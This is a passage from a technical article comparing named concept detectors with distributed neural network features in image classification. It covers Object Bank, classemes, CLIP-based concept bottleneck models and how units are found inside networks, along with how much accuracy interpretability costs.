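# Interpretable concept detectors versus distributed neural network features, and what interpretability costs in accuracy

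## Two ways to describe an image: named concepts and distributed activations

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "ambulance" or "zebra". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from examples. Before choosing a class, such a network converts the image into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A person could rarely put into words what any one of these numbers means. Another way to describe the same image is to score it for things people can name, such as a wheel, stripes, sky or fur. The same kind of classifier can use either list. The named scores are easier for people to understand, but using them may make the classifier less accurate, and the scores may not measure what they are named after.

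### From pixels to a vector

For years the convolutional network was the standard network for images, and it is still the easiest to explain. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes how a small grid of weights, called the kernel, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. These sums, arranged by position, form a map with high values where the image resembles the kernel's pattern. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a pattern that shifts in the image also shifts in the map.

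A colour image has three input channels (red, green and blue), and the kernel has a separate slice of weights for each. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works through an example with two channels. In the top left corner, one slice gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 and the other gives 37, so the output is their sum, 56. A layer contains many kernels, and each produces its own output map. Each kernel in the next layer takes all of these maps as input, typically after a simple nonlinear step such as setting negative values to zero.

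A *unit* is one output channel of a layer, and its *activation* is its value for a given input. In a convolutional layer, a unit produces a map of activations, one per position. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses "unit" for single neurons as well as for channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer as a cube of numbers, with position in the image along two axes and the channel along the third. Early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, later layers to more complex patterns, and the last convolutional layers to objects or parts of objects.

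A classifier labels the whole image, so each unit's activation map has to be summarized. Global pooling replaces each map with a single number, either its maximum or its mean. If a unit has activation 1 at one of four positions and 0 at the rest, the maximum is 1 and the mean is 0.25. The maximum shows whether the pattern occurs anywhere in the image and the mean shows how much of the image it covers, but neither preserves its location. AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, has 256 units in its last convolutional layer, so global pooling there would produce a vector of 256 numbers. Many newer networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute a vector for each patch. Averaging these vectors serves the same purpose as global pooling.

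### Reusing the vector on a new task

Large networks take a lot of data and computing to train, so people train them once and reuse them. The reused part, which turns an image into a vector, is called the *backbone*. A *transfer task* is any task other than the one the backbone was trained on. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) applies four frozen backbones, each pretrained in a different way, to two transfer tasks: distinguishing bird species and distinguishing car models.

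A *linear probe* is the simplest way to classify an image from the activations of a frozen backbone. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) gives the formula y = Wz, where z is the vector of activations and W is a table of weights with one row per class. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. Training changes only W, so a good result means that the activations already contained the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

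A probe's accuracy depends on how it is fitted. One probe in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) is trained on 50 images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs. A tenth of those images are used to choose how heavily to penalise large weights, and the final fit uses all 50,000. Another probe in the same work is trained on the full ImageNet training set of more than a million images. Both results are called linear probe accuracy. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) points out that because linear probing changes only the last layer, the network cannot adapt its internal representation to images unlike those it was trained on, and that good scores on clean benchmarks may hide this weakness.

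### Concepts and concept detectors

A *concept* is a property that a person can name and recognise in an image, such as an object, part, material, texture or colour. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) treats a concept as a function from images to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between mean it is present to some degree.

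A *concept detector* is a unit or classifier whose output rises when a particular concept is present. Some detectors already exist inside a network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted a unit as a detector when the regions where it was most active overlapped sufficiently with the regions people had marked as showing the concept. Other detectors are trained. For example, someone can collect images with and without wheels and fit a classifier, often on the backbone's vector, to tell them apart. In both cases the output is only an estimate of the concept, and a score labelled "wheel" may respond to roads instead.

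### Local and distributed codes

The choice between numbers that can be named and numbers that can't is older than modern image recognition. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a code local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed code, a pattern over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities.

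In a local code with two units, one unit might have activation 1 when an image shows stripes and the other when it shows a wheel. Rotating the plane of activations by 45 degrees gives a distributed code, in which an image at (a, b) moves to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

| The image shows | Local code | Same code, turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| A wheel only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
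| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the rotation, the first unit has activation 0 for an image with both stripes and a wheel, and also for an image with neither. The second unit has the same activation for stripes alone as for a wheel alone. Neither unit is therefore a stripe detector or a wheel detector.

A linear classifier, however, can detect stripes equally well in either code. In the local code, it can use the weights (1, 0) and answer yes when the sum exceeds 0.5. In the turned code, it can use the weights (0.71, 0.71), and the four sums are still 1, 0, 1 and 0. This works for any angle and any number of units, because turning the weights along with the activations leaves every weighted sum unchanged. The turned code still represents "striped", but as a direction, which is a fixed combination of units. Dive into Deep Learning makes the same point about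 real convolutional networks, where a direction in channel space, rather than a single channel, may detect edges.

Although a linear classifier can do the same things with either code, what it learns from a limited number of examples can depend on the code. Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier, makes identical predictions on turned and unturned data if it penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that sum is 1 for both codes. L1 regularisation instead penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for the local code and 1.41 for the turned code, so turning the data can change the predictions. L1 regularisation favours classifiers that rely on few inputs.

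The effect can be large. Ng ran simulations with 100 training examples, up to 1,000 inputs and a single input that mattered. The L1 method kept its error very low, while the error of the squared penalty approached 0.5, the same as random guessing. More data narrows the gap but does not close it. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied the case of more examples (n) than inputs (d), with random labels whose probabilities depend on only s of the inputs. Any rotation-invariant method has an excess error of at least the order of (d − 1)/n, whereas a simple method that is not rotation-invariant achieves the order of s log d / n. Named axes can therefore help a learner when a task depends on only a few of the named concepts, though whether real image tasks do is an empirical question.

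Distributed codes help a network generalize to similar things. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local code, the obvious way to store this fact changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections. In a distributed code, chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, so the change carries over to gorillas automatically. Hinton and colleagues granted that a single unit is easier to name than a pattern, but they warned that people often mistakenly feel they understand a hand-built local network when its behavior depends on many interacting influences.

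### Why people want named scores

The most common reason for using named concepts is to let people inspect how a model reached its answer. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose units are unusually easy to interpret, to trace how detecting floppy ears contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever". A person can judge whether floppy ears are a sensible reason for that answer, which they couldn't do if told only that unit 137 was high. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), demand for such explanations is strongest in sensitive applications such as medicine and finance.

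Named scores also let people correct a decision. If mud hides a wheel and the wheel score is near 0, someone who can see the vehicle can set the score to 1 and run the final classifier again. Concept bottleneck models, networks that predict concept scores and derive the label from them, allow this kind of correction by design. People can't correct raw activations this way because no one knows what the right values would be.

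The third use is finding systematic errors. If a boat classifier puts most of its weight on "water", an engineer can predict that it will fail on a photograph of a boat in a car park, and can then collect such photographs.

This all assumes that each score measures the concept it is named after. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) notes that a concept-level explanation can be readable without being reliable, and proposes disturbing the evidence for a concept to see whether its score changes. A single name can also cover several distinct features. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them, and a single "floppy ear" score would merge them. This would reduce accuracy in distinguishing two breeds that differ mainly in how far their ears droop.

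### Three questions that people run together

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating evidence on one question as an answer to another.

Researchers who ask whether a network's units match human concepts compare the units' activations with labels. Some researchers reject the question's premise. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) discusses sceptics including Leavitt and Morcos, who complain that work on concepts in networks relies too much on intuition and too little on testable hypotheses, and who recommend thinking in terms of distributed representations.

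Detectors can match their concepts well without making a classifier that sees only the concept scores as accurate. For example, flawless detectors for "red" and "round" will not separate two bird species that differ only in the beak. A poor match does not imply poor accuracy either. The rotated code above has no nameable unit but supports exactly the same linear decisions, and Bau and colleagues also found that match and accuracy were independent when they rotated a layer of a trained network.

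Only experiments with people can show whether these descriptions help them, and the outcome depends on the task. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested 481 participants on images that strongly activated either a single neuron or a direction found by dictionary learning, a family of methods that re-describe a layer in terms of new directions. Participants recognised a common visual pattern more reliably for the directions, especially in deeper layers. This is good evidence that single neurons are often the wrong place to look for meaning. Because the task was to spot a pattern, the study doesn't show whether the directions help anyone make better decisions. According to *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers had not systematically studied even the more modest question of whether the concepts that a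 method marks as important fit human understanding.

### Accuracy lost, compared with what?

The measured loss in accuracy from using named concepts depends on which classifier is used for comparison. In an invented example, a classifier built on concept scores identifies the bird species correctly in 76% of images, a linear probe on the same backbone does so in 80%, and a larger network trained end to end on birds does so in 90%. The loss is 4 points against the probe and 14 against the larger network. Most of the 14-point gap comes from the network's size and the freedom to adjust every weight. Only the comparison with the linear probe comes close to isolating the effect of replacing activations with named scores, and only if both classifiers had the same training images and equally careful tuning. Someone choosing a system to deploy may still care more about the 14-point gap.

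Kůr and colleagues instead evaluate concepts against the original model's output. Their model completeness error is the smallest average gap achievable between that output and the output of a predictor that reads only the concept representations. An error of zero means that the concepts retain all the information needed to reproduce the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A set of concepts can therefore be complete even when the model is inaccurate, and a concept classifier can be more accurate than the model while disagreeing with some of its answers.

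Matched comparisons are hard to arrange. *GeoCore-9B* (2026), a paper on a generative model for satellite images, compares the model with a control backbone using the same images, data splits, linear-head design and training schedule, but the two feature vectors still differ in width and extraction method. The control also served as a teacher during the model's training. Measuring how much that teaching contributed to the model's success on new tasks would require probing a version trained without a teacher.

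## Banks of separately trained detectors, compared with network activations on new tasks

The most direct way to get named scores is to train a separate detector for each concept on its own labelled pictures, then freeze them all. A *concept bank* is a fixed collection of such detectors, whose scores together describe any new image. Computer vision researchers built large banks around 2010, before deep networks took over image recognition, hoping that objects would describe a picture better than edges and textures did. For a few years, results seemed to support this idea. Network activations then beat the banks by a wide margin, but the two methods differed in many ways besides whether their features were named. Tests that use the same backbone network for both find much smaller differences, and concept scores have sometimes performed better when there were very few training examples.

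### Object Bank, step by step

In 2010, researchers usually described images using statistics of edge directions and textures. These statistics can be very similar for a forested mountain and a city street, although no person would confuse the two. Li, Su and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Object Bank* to describe a scene by the objects in it, much as one might describe a document by its words.

To choose the objects, they ranked object names by frequency in several large image collections, took the thousand most frequent in each, and kept the 200 or so that the collections had in common. A small share of object classes accounts for most of the objects in everyday photographs, so a short list can cover most of them. For each object, they trained a detector on 100 to 200 images in which people had drawn a box around it. They used shape-based detectors for things with a definite shape, such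 as cars and tables, and texture classifiers for sky, road and sand.

To describe a new image, Li and colleagues run every detector across it at 12 scales, so that a sailboat can register whether it is near or far. Each run produces a map of responses. They divide the map into cells in three ways, as the whole image, a 2 × 2 grid and a 4 × 4 grid, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 cells, and they keep only the maximum response in each cell. The whole-image cell alone would amount to global max pooling. The other 20 cells preserve a rough idea of where the object is. One detector therefore contributes 12 × 21 = 252 numbers, and 200 detectors contribute 200 × 12 × 21 = 50,400. (The compression experiments in the same paper start from 44,604 numbers, which corresponds to 177 detectors.)

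For each scene class, a logistic regression then separates that class from all the others. With 50,400 inputs and at most 100 training images per class, such a classifier can easily overfit, so it needs a penalty on its weights. L1 regularisation would discard individual inputs, such as the sailboat response at one scale in one corner. To discard whole objects instead, Li and colleagues grouped the weights by object and penalised the sum of the groups' lengths, where a group's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

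Suppose there are two objects, a sailboat and a table, with two weights each. The grouped penalty is 5 if the sailboat's weights are (3, 4) and the table's are (0, 0), but 3 + 4 = 7 if they are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The L1 penalty would be 7 in both cases. The grouped penalty therefore favours classifiers that rely on few objects. Like L1 regularisation, it is not rotation-invariant, so this classifier can benefit from inputs that correspond to individual objects.

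Object Bank reached 80.9% accuracy on 15-Scene, which has 15 types of scene, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier method. On UIUC-Sports, which has eight kinds of sporting event, it reached 76.3%, compared with 73.4%. The largest gain was on MIT Indoor, which has 67 kinds of room, shop and other interior, where accuracy rose from 26% to 37.6%. Li and colleagues point out that a living room and a bedroom share much of their texture and differ mainly in the objects they contain.

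The fitted weights were also easy to interpret. For "sailing", the objects with very high weights included sailboat, boat and sky. For "beach", the cloud detector had weight mostly in the upper half of the picture. Li and colleagues could discard three quarters of the numbers and lose less than 3% in accuracy. At that level of reduction, the version with grouped weights used at most 45 objects.

### Did the objects matter?

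Any collection of 50,400 filter responses contains a lot of information about an image, so Li and colleagues built a "pseudo" object bank as a control. It used the same number of detectors, the same detector structure and the same feature extraction method, but had random weights instead of learned ones. They compared the two banks on one of their datasets, and the real one did clearly better.

The control shows that training the detectors was worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that the objects were the right thing to train them on, because random weights lack much more than a meaning. A bank trained to tell apart arbitrary heaps of photographs would also respond to real visual patterns, and it would have been a tougher opponent. (Researchers have since put a related question to concept layers named by language models, by giving them random words as names.)

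Two further results from the same paper help explain where the accuracy comes from. On a set of nine scene types, Li and colleagues predicted the scene from the objects that people had marked in each image, and got 90% right. With perfect detectors, this method would therefore still have misclassified about one image in ten. When they described each image by the detected objects, with their locations and scores, instead of the full response maps, accuracy on 15-Scene fell from 80.9% to 62.0%.

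That large drop casts doubt on the idea that the bank works like a list of objects. Much of the useful information seems to lie in weak and partial responses, such as a sailboat detector's faint response to a pointed roof. A classifier can use these responses, but the label "sailboat" describes them poorly.

### Classemes and the dumb detectors

Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon (2010), in *Efficient Object Category Recognition Using Classemes*, accepted this from the start. They wanted a search engine that could find pictures of any new category in a database of millions, given a few examples from the user. This required a very short description of each image that would work with fast linear classifiers.

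They took 2,659 category names from a vocabulary designed for labelling video, typed each into an image search engine and downloaded the top 150 pictures, with nobody checking whether they fitted the name. They then trained one classifier per name, using a slow nonlinear method that combines 13 kinds of low-level feature. They called the classifiers' outputs classemes. These describe the image as a whole and don't indicate where anything is in it.

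In *Classemes*, a later book chapter, Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon called the category recognisers of the day "essentially quite dumb". They said that a "swimmer" recogniser responds mainly to the texture of water, and a "bomber plane" recogniser is partly tuned to C-shaped curves like the nose of an aircraft, but that such patterns are useful for recognising other things. Their "duck" classifier combined "body of water", "bomber plane", "swimmer", "walking" and "straight". After looking at the training pictures, they suggested that "walking" might actually detect an upside-down V outdoors.

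The project's web page *weighted classemes* lists the classemes with the largest positive or negative weights for each of 256 object categories. The categories are ordered by how accurately the classifier recognises them. Some entries make sense, such as "clocktower" for skyscrapers. But the list for tweezers, which rank fourth in accuracy, includes "national flag" and "electromagnetic radiation", and the list for Mars, also near the top, includes "whale" and "crustacean". A classifier can therefore recognise a new category accurately even when the names of its most heavily weighted classemes don't explain how.

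On Caltech-256, the benchmark that contains these categories, classemes reached 36% accuracy with 200 bytes per image, while the best method of the time reached 42% but required orders of magnitude more computation. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, was less than half as accurate on the same low-level features without the bank as it was on classemes. The bank added nonlinear processing and training on several hundred thousand web images, and neither depends on the detectors' names being correct. Removing the 28 classemes that overlapped with the test categories made almost no difference.

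Li and colleagues tested Object Bank on the same benchmark and reported 39%, against 36% for classemes. They attributed the lead to Object Bank's record of where objects are. But the 36% matches the figure for the 200-byte version of classemes, and Object Bank needs tens of thousands of numbers per image, so some of the lead may come from its longer description.

### Combining object scores with global features

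If named detectors pick up something that whole-image statistics miss, using both should work better than using either alone. Althoff, Song and Darrell (2014), in *Detection Bank*, tested this on 2,025 videos of 15 kinds of event, such as birthday parties and changing a tyre. They ran object detectors on still frames, kept only detections above a threshold, and merged overlapping ones. For each cell of the image, they recorded the sum of the detection scores, the number of detections, and whether there were any. A person might reason from similar counts, inferring a birthday from many candles and balloons and no wedding dress.

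| Features | Accuracy on 15 video events |
|---|---|
| Global texture features | 45.10% |
| Object Bank | 58.95% |
| Detection Bank | 56.74% |
| Global features + Object Bank | 59.07% |
| Global features + Detection Bank | 61.27% |
| Object Bank + Detection Bank | 68.26% |
| All of them | 68.63% |

Adding global features to the object counts raised accuracy by 4.5 points, so the two complement each other. Adding them to Object Bank barely helped, perhaps because its dense response maps already contain most of the same texture information. The biggest gain came from combining the object counts with Object Bank, even though they draw largely on the same detectors. When Althoff and colleagues used only the 208 detectors taken from Object Bank, the counts alone reached 49.26%, well below the response maps, but adding them to the response maps still brought accuracy to 66.79%. Counts of confident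 detections and maps of graded responses evidently provide different information, even when the same named detectors produce both.

The choice of concepts also mattered. Adding 29 detectors to the 208 raised the accuracy of the counts from 49.26% to 56.74%. Nine of the 29 were for objects picked from the written descriptions of the events, including cake, candle, goat and tyre. Removing all 29 from the full combination lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Althoff and colleagues did not settle how much meaningful categories differ from a large number of random filter responses, the question that motivates the pseudo bank.

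### Network features overtake the banks

In 2014 named detectors fell behind network activations. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) took OverFeat, a convolutional network (CNN) trained to recognise 1,000 object classes, and trained linear SVMs on the 4,096 activations of one of its late layers. They did this for a series of tasks without retraining the network. On MIT Indoor, the plain CNN features scored 58.4%, compared with 37.6% for Object Bank. The score rose to 69.0% when they also added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features. They concluded that researchers must compare any new recognition algorithm with a simple classifier on generic deep features, which is essentially a linear probe.

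The gap of 21 to 31 points doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using named concepts, because the two descriptions had little in common except the test images. Object Bank's detectors used methods from the 2000s and were trained on 100 to 200 images each, or at most about 40,000 in total, while OverFeat was trained on 1.2 million. OverFeat was also trained to predict human category names, and Razavian and colleagues took their features from a layer before the final named outputs.

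Other rows of the same table show how much accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to naming. The extra training copies and rescaling alone added 10.6 points. Improved Fisher vectors, an unnamed description with more than 200,000 numbers built from hand-designed features, scored 60.8%, and a system of automatically selected part detectors scored 64.0%, both higher than the plain CNN features. Object Bank had fallen behind hand-designed methods too, so the table mainly shows that its detectors were out of date. Measuring the effect of naming would require building the named detectors on the network's own activations.

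### A network's outputs as a ready-made bank

The final outputs of a network trained on object classes are already a set of detectors of this kind. *Transferring Object-Scene Convolutional Neural Networks for Event Recognition in Still Images* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used the outputs of two networks, one for 1,000 objects and one for 205 scenes, as generic detectors on photographs of cultural events. For the Beltane fire festival, "torch" responded strongly. For Aomori Nebuta, a Japanese festival with large painted floats, the strongest object response was "comic book". The pictures probably resemble comic art, so the score helps identify the event even though it names the wrong object. The earlier example of the swimmer and the water texture shows the same effect in a much weaker detector.

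Scores for a whole image also mix together things that appear in different places. Dixit, Chen and colleagues (*Scene Classification With Semantic Fisher Vectors*, 2015) therefore applied an object-recognition network to many patches of a scene and kept the class probabilities for each patch. In a bedroom, the network might assign a high probability to "lamp" for one patch and to "quilt" for another. They then summarised the patches with a Fisher vector, which records how the parameters of a statistical model of typical patches would have to change to fit the image's patches.

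The method keeps local detail that a single global vector would average away, but its output is harder to interpret. Each patch has named scores, whereas the entries of the Fisher vector describe shifts in a statistical model, so a person can't read them as amounts of lamp or quilt. The summary step also needs to suit the features. Dixit and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Object based Scene Representations using Fisher Scores of Local Subspace Projections*, reported that the usual Fisher vectors were ineffective on the high-dimensional, highly nonlinear features of deep networks.

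### The same activations, with and without concepts

In *Complex Event Recognition from Images with Few Training Examples*, Ahsan, Sun and colleagues (2017) came much closer to a fair test. They trained their concept detectors on a CNN's activations and compared the detector scores with those same activations.

They took 150 kinds of social event from Wikipedia, from ballroom dances to annual protests, and collected the tags of 200 Flickr photographs for each. They extracted phrases from these tags, choosing ones likely to name something and to return similar-looking pictures, so "birthday cake" ranked above "economy". They added words with similar meanings, removed duplicates and slang, and ended with 856 event concepts. Image searches for these concepts returned about 86,000 pictures.

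For every picture, Ahsan and colleagues computed the 4,096 activations of fc7, a layer near the end of AlexNet, using a version of the network trained on both objects and scenes. They then fitted one logistic regression per concept. Pictures of a "birthday party" make misleading negative examples for "birthday celebrations", so they grouped concepts by the similarity of their names and drew negative examples only from other groups. A new image gets 856 concept scores, which a linear SVM uses to recognise the event.

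In the one-example test, the SVM trained on one image of the event and one image of something else. Half the test images showed the event, so random guessing would get 50%. In the other test, the SVM trained on 70% of the data. The table gives results on four datasets: UIUC-Sports, SocEID (common social events, collected by Ahsan and colleagues), WIDER (61 event classes), and RED (specific news events such as the Nepal earthquake). "Web network" is a CNN that other researchers had trained on about 2.1 million web images. "Event network" is AlexNet after further training on WIDER, so it has no entry for that dataset.

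| Features given to the SVM | UIUC-Sports | SocEID | WIDER | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One positive example* | | | | |
| AlexNet fc7 | 59.79% | 52.57% | 55.40% | 55.94% |
| Web network fc7 | 55.39% | 60.89% | 58.14% | 56.92% |
| Event network fc7 | 70.81% | 58.11% | – | 54.58% |
| 856 concept scores | 82.09% | 62.98% | 58.29% | 58.59% |
| *70% of the data* | | | | |
| AlexNet fc7 | 96.47% | 86.42% | 77.94% | 77.86% |
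| Web network fc7 | 95.16% | 83.66% | 77.85% | 79.39% |
| Event network fc7 | 93.85% | 80.42% | – | 76.64% |
| 856 concept scores | 96.68% | 85.39% | 78.59% | 77.57% |

With plenty of data, 856 named concept scores are about as accurate as AlexNet's 4,096 unnamed activations. The concepts lead by 0.21 points on UIUC-Sports and 0.65 on WIDER, and trail by 1.03 on SocEID and 0.29 on RED. The gap in the MIT Indoor table is much larger, which supports the view that the older detectors caused it.

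With one example, the concepts outperform fc7 on all four datasets, by 22.3 points on UIUC-Sports, 10.4 on SocEID and less than 3 on the other two. This needs explaining, because every concept score is a function of fc7 and so can contain no information about the image that fc7 lacks.

The most likely explanation is the concept classifiers' extra training. A linear SVM trained on two images puts the boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them, so every difference between the images affects the boundary, including the weather and the camera angle. The concept classifiers had already learned from 86,000 images which patterns in fc7 distinguish one event from another, so their scores reduce incidental differences and amplify relevant ones.

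This help was very specific for some test classes. The sports photographs include rowing, and the concepts that fired most often on them include "rowing championships" and "rowing regatta". The SVM had only one labelled picture of rowing, but the detectors it relied on had learned from search results for several kinds of rowing. Ahsan and colleagues attribute the strong result on UIUC-Sports to the many sports in their initial list of events.

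The networks in the table with unnamed activations support the same conclusion. Extra training on event photographs raised the event network's accuracy on UIUC-Sports from 59.79% to 70.81%, about half of the concepts' advantage. On SocEID, the web network made up 8.3 points of the concepts' 10.4-point advantage. Extra training helped only when it was relevant. The web network did worse than AlexNet on sports, as did the event network on the news events.

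The gain comes from which patterns the 856 scores retain. Names were a convenient way to collect pictures for selecting those patterns, but having named axes does not itself improve accuracy. An ordinary linear SVM is rotation-invariant, so rotating the scores into 856 mixtures that can't be named would still give 82.09%.

RED provides the strongest evidence that a concept bank transfers to new events, because none of its categories was in the initial list. Averaged over five random draws of the training images, the concepts have a modest advantage on RED: they beat AlexNet by 2.65 points and the best alternative by 1.67, and they rank first in 10 of 21 categories. A decisive experiment would be to train AlexNet further on the same 86,000 web pictures and then use its unnamed activations. If those activations matched the concept scores, the web pictures would account for the whole gain.

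### Comparisons on a modern backbone

More recent comparisons mostly use CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and text in one vector space, so the distance between them can be used to score how well a phrase fits an image. This makes a bank much less laborious to build, because a phrase can replace a separately trained detector. Studies compare the resulting classifiers, called concept bottleneck models, with a linear probe on the same backbone, a comparison that was never made for Object Bank.

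Gong, Zhang and Dou made this comparison in *Concepts from Representations* (2026), using 11 datasets and one version of CLIP. Their method, PCBM-ReD, approximates each image's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few concept phrases, and the weights are the concept scores. It discards the remainder and trains a linear classifier on the sum. LaBo, an earlier method, uses phrases written by a language model, and Res-CBM adds concepts step by step to fill gaps in its list.

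| Dataset | Linear probe | PCBM-ReD | LaBo | Res-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.90% | 84.48% | 83.97% | 82.98% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 84.54% | 84.80% | 81.90% | 79.27% |
| Aircraft models | 64.03% | 62.95% | 61.42% | 54.67% |
| Textures | 81.68% | 81.44% | 77.30% | 75.77% |
| Satellite images | 94.98% | 93.31% | 91.22% | 91.67% |
| Average of all 11 | 87.38% | 86.97% | 85.72% | 83.39% |

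Using named concepts lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 4 points on average, depending on the method. Two of the three methods show no loss on ImageNet, but on aircraft models the loss ranges from 1.1 to 9.4 points, perhaps because the details that distinguish variants of an airliner are hard to put into short phrases. *V2C-CBM* (2025), which introduces another concept model, includes a similar comparison and reports the spread over repeated runs. On aircraft, the linear probe scores 64.0% and LaBo 61.3%, each with a spread of less than 0.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

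The choice of backbone has affected these scores far more than the use of named concepts. On the same bird dataset, the plain network features of Razavian and colleagues reached 53.3% in 2014, using a box drawn around each bird. The linear probe on CLIP scores 31 points higher, and PCBM-ReD differs from that probe by a quarter of a point. PCBM-ReD's small lead on ImageNet and birds may not come from its concepts, because Gong and colleagues start their classifier from CLIP's text vectors for the class names, an advantage that an ordinary linear probe lacks.

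They also tested classification without any training images, by comparing each image's vector with the text vectors of the class names. CLIP's original vectors averaged 69.69% accuracy and the sums of concept phrases 69.73%. On ImageNet, they scored 72.90% and 72.89%. The sums are almost equivalent to the original vectors for telling classes apart, so it is unsurprising that a classifier trained on them does almost as well as the probe. For the same reason, high accuracy is weak evidence that an image with a large score for a phrase shows what the phrase describes.

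Object Bank was also meant to serve every task with a single bank and to record where each object is in an image. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) revives both aims with a bank of concepts learned from CLIP's vectors for individual image patches. Each concept therefore has a map over the image, as each object detector did in 2010. *CFM* discovers the concepts in the activations and names them afterwards, instead of training a detector for each name. The paper reports results competitive with opaque models in classification, image captioning and segmentation. Segmentation requires labelling every region of an image, so scores for the image as a whole would be of little use.

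## Finding and naming concept detectors inside an ordinary network

A concept bank needs labelled pictures for every concept in it. But a network trained for some other purpose may already contain units that behave like concept detectors, in which case someone only has to find and name them. Finding candidates is fairly easy. Naming them correctly is harder, and some common checks don't distinguish a good name from one that is far too broad.

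### Object detectors in a scene classifier

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, and the other had learned 205 kinds of scene from 2.4 million photographs. The scene photographs were labelled only with the type of place, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", with no objects such as beds or paintings marked.

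To test whether the network relied on objects anyway, the researchers took photographs in which people had outlined every object. They repeatedly deleted the object whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained almost to the end in 87% of bedrooms, as did the bookcase in 96% of bookstores. The wall remained that long in only 28% of bedrooms.

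They then studied single units by covering small patches of each unit's most activating images, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recording where this changed the activation. A unit in the last convolutional layer could in principle respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected its activation was only about 72 pixels wide. Online workers saw these regions from each unit's top 60 images, named what the regions had in common and marked the images that did not fit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a name that fitted more than 75% of their images.

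Units in the early layers were mostly named for colours and simple patterns. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, more than in the network trained on objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people, and six each detected a particular type of lamp. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative (0.84) than with how often the object appeared (0.54). Networks seem to form detectors for whatever helps with their training task.

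### Less flattering counts for parts and attributes

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, suspected that judging from a few strong activations was too optimistic. They took a version of AlexNet that had been further trained for object detection and tested it on 105 object parts, such as wheels, ears and torsos, whose locations people had marked.

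To give the units the best chance of detecting parts, the researchers searched for each part only inside a box around the right kind of object, adjusted the position and size of each response to fit the part, and looked for the best combination of units. They scored the results by average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most instances with few false alarms. The score exceeded 30%, a threshold they considered generous, for only 34 of the 105 parts. For 71 parts, however, some combination of units found more than half the instances. Many units therefore respond to a part but also to other things.

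Annotators also judged every pairing of a unit with one of 16 object classes, checking whether at least seven of the unit's top ten images of that class showed the same thing. On average, 7% of units matched a part of the object, 3% matched background such as grass, 10% matched something else (often a colour or texture), and about 78% matched nothing.

This result and the 60% that Zhou and colleagues found came from different questions, so they do not necessarily conflict. Their workers saw the images from the whole collection that activated each unit most strongly. The later annotators also had to judge, for example, how a unit that detects dogs behaves on pictures of buses. So the 78% does not mean that 78% of units have no nameable concept at all.

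Attributes such as "furry", "wet" and "striped" are harder still to match to a single unit. Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem, in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* (2015), recorded all of AlexNet's roughly 660,000 activations, counting each position in a feature map separately. They fitted a linear classifier for each of 25 attributes, with an L1 limit that forced it to use few activations. The classifiers needed about 1.2% of the activations, or almost 8,000 per attribute, spread over all the layers.

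Given one new image with an attribute and one without, these classifiers gave the image with the attribute the higher score 89% of the time on average. Attributes that often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", relied on many of the same activations. The attribute information is easy to extract, but it is spread across many activations rather than held in single units, such as one for "furry".

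### Network Dissection, step by step

Having people inspect every unit is slow, and different people describe the same unit in different words. Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, instead used a fixed procedure and a collection of images called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled".

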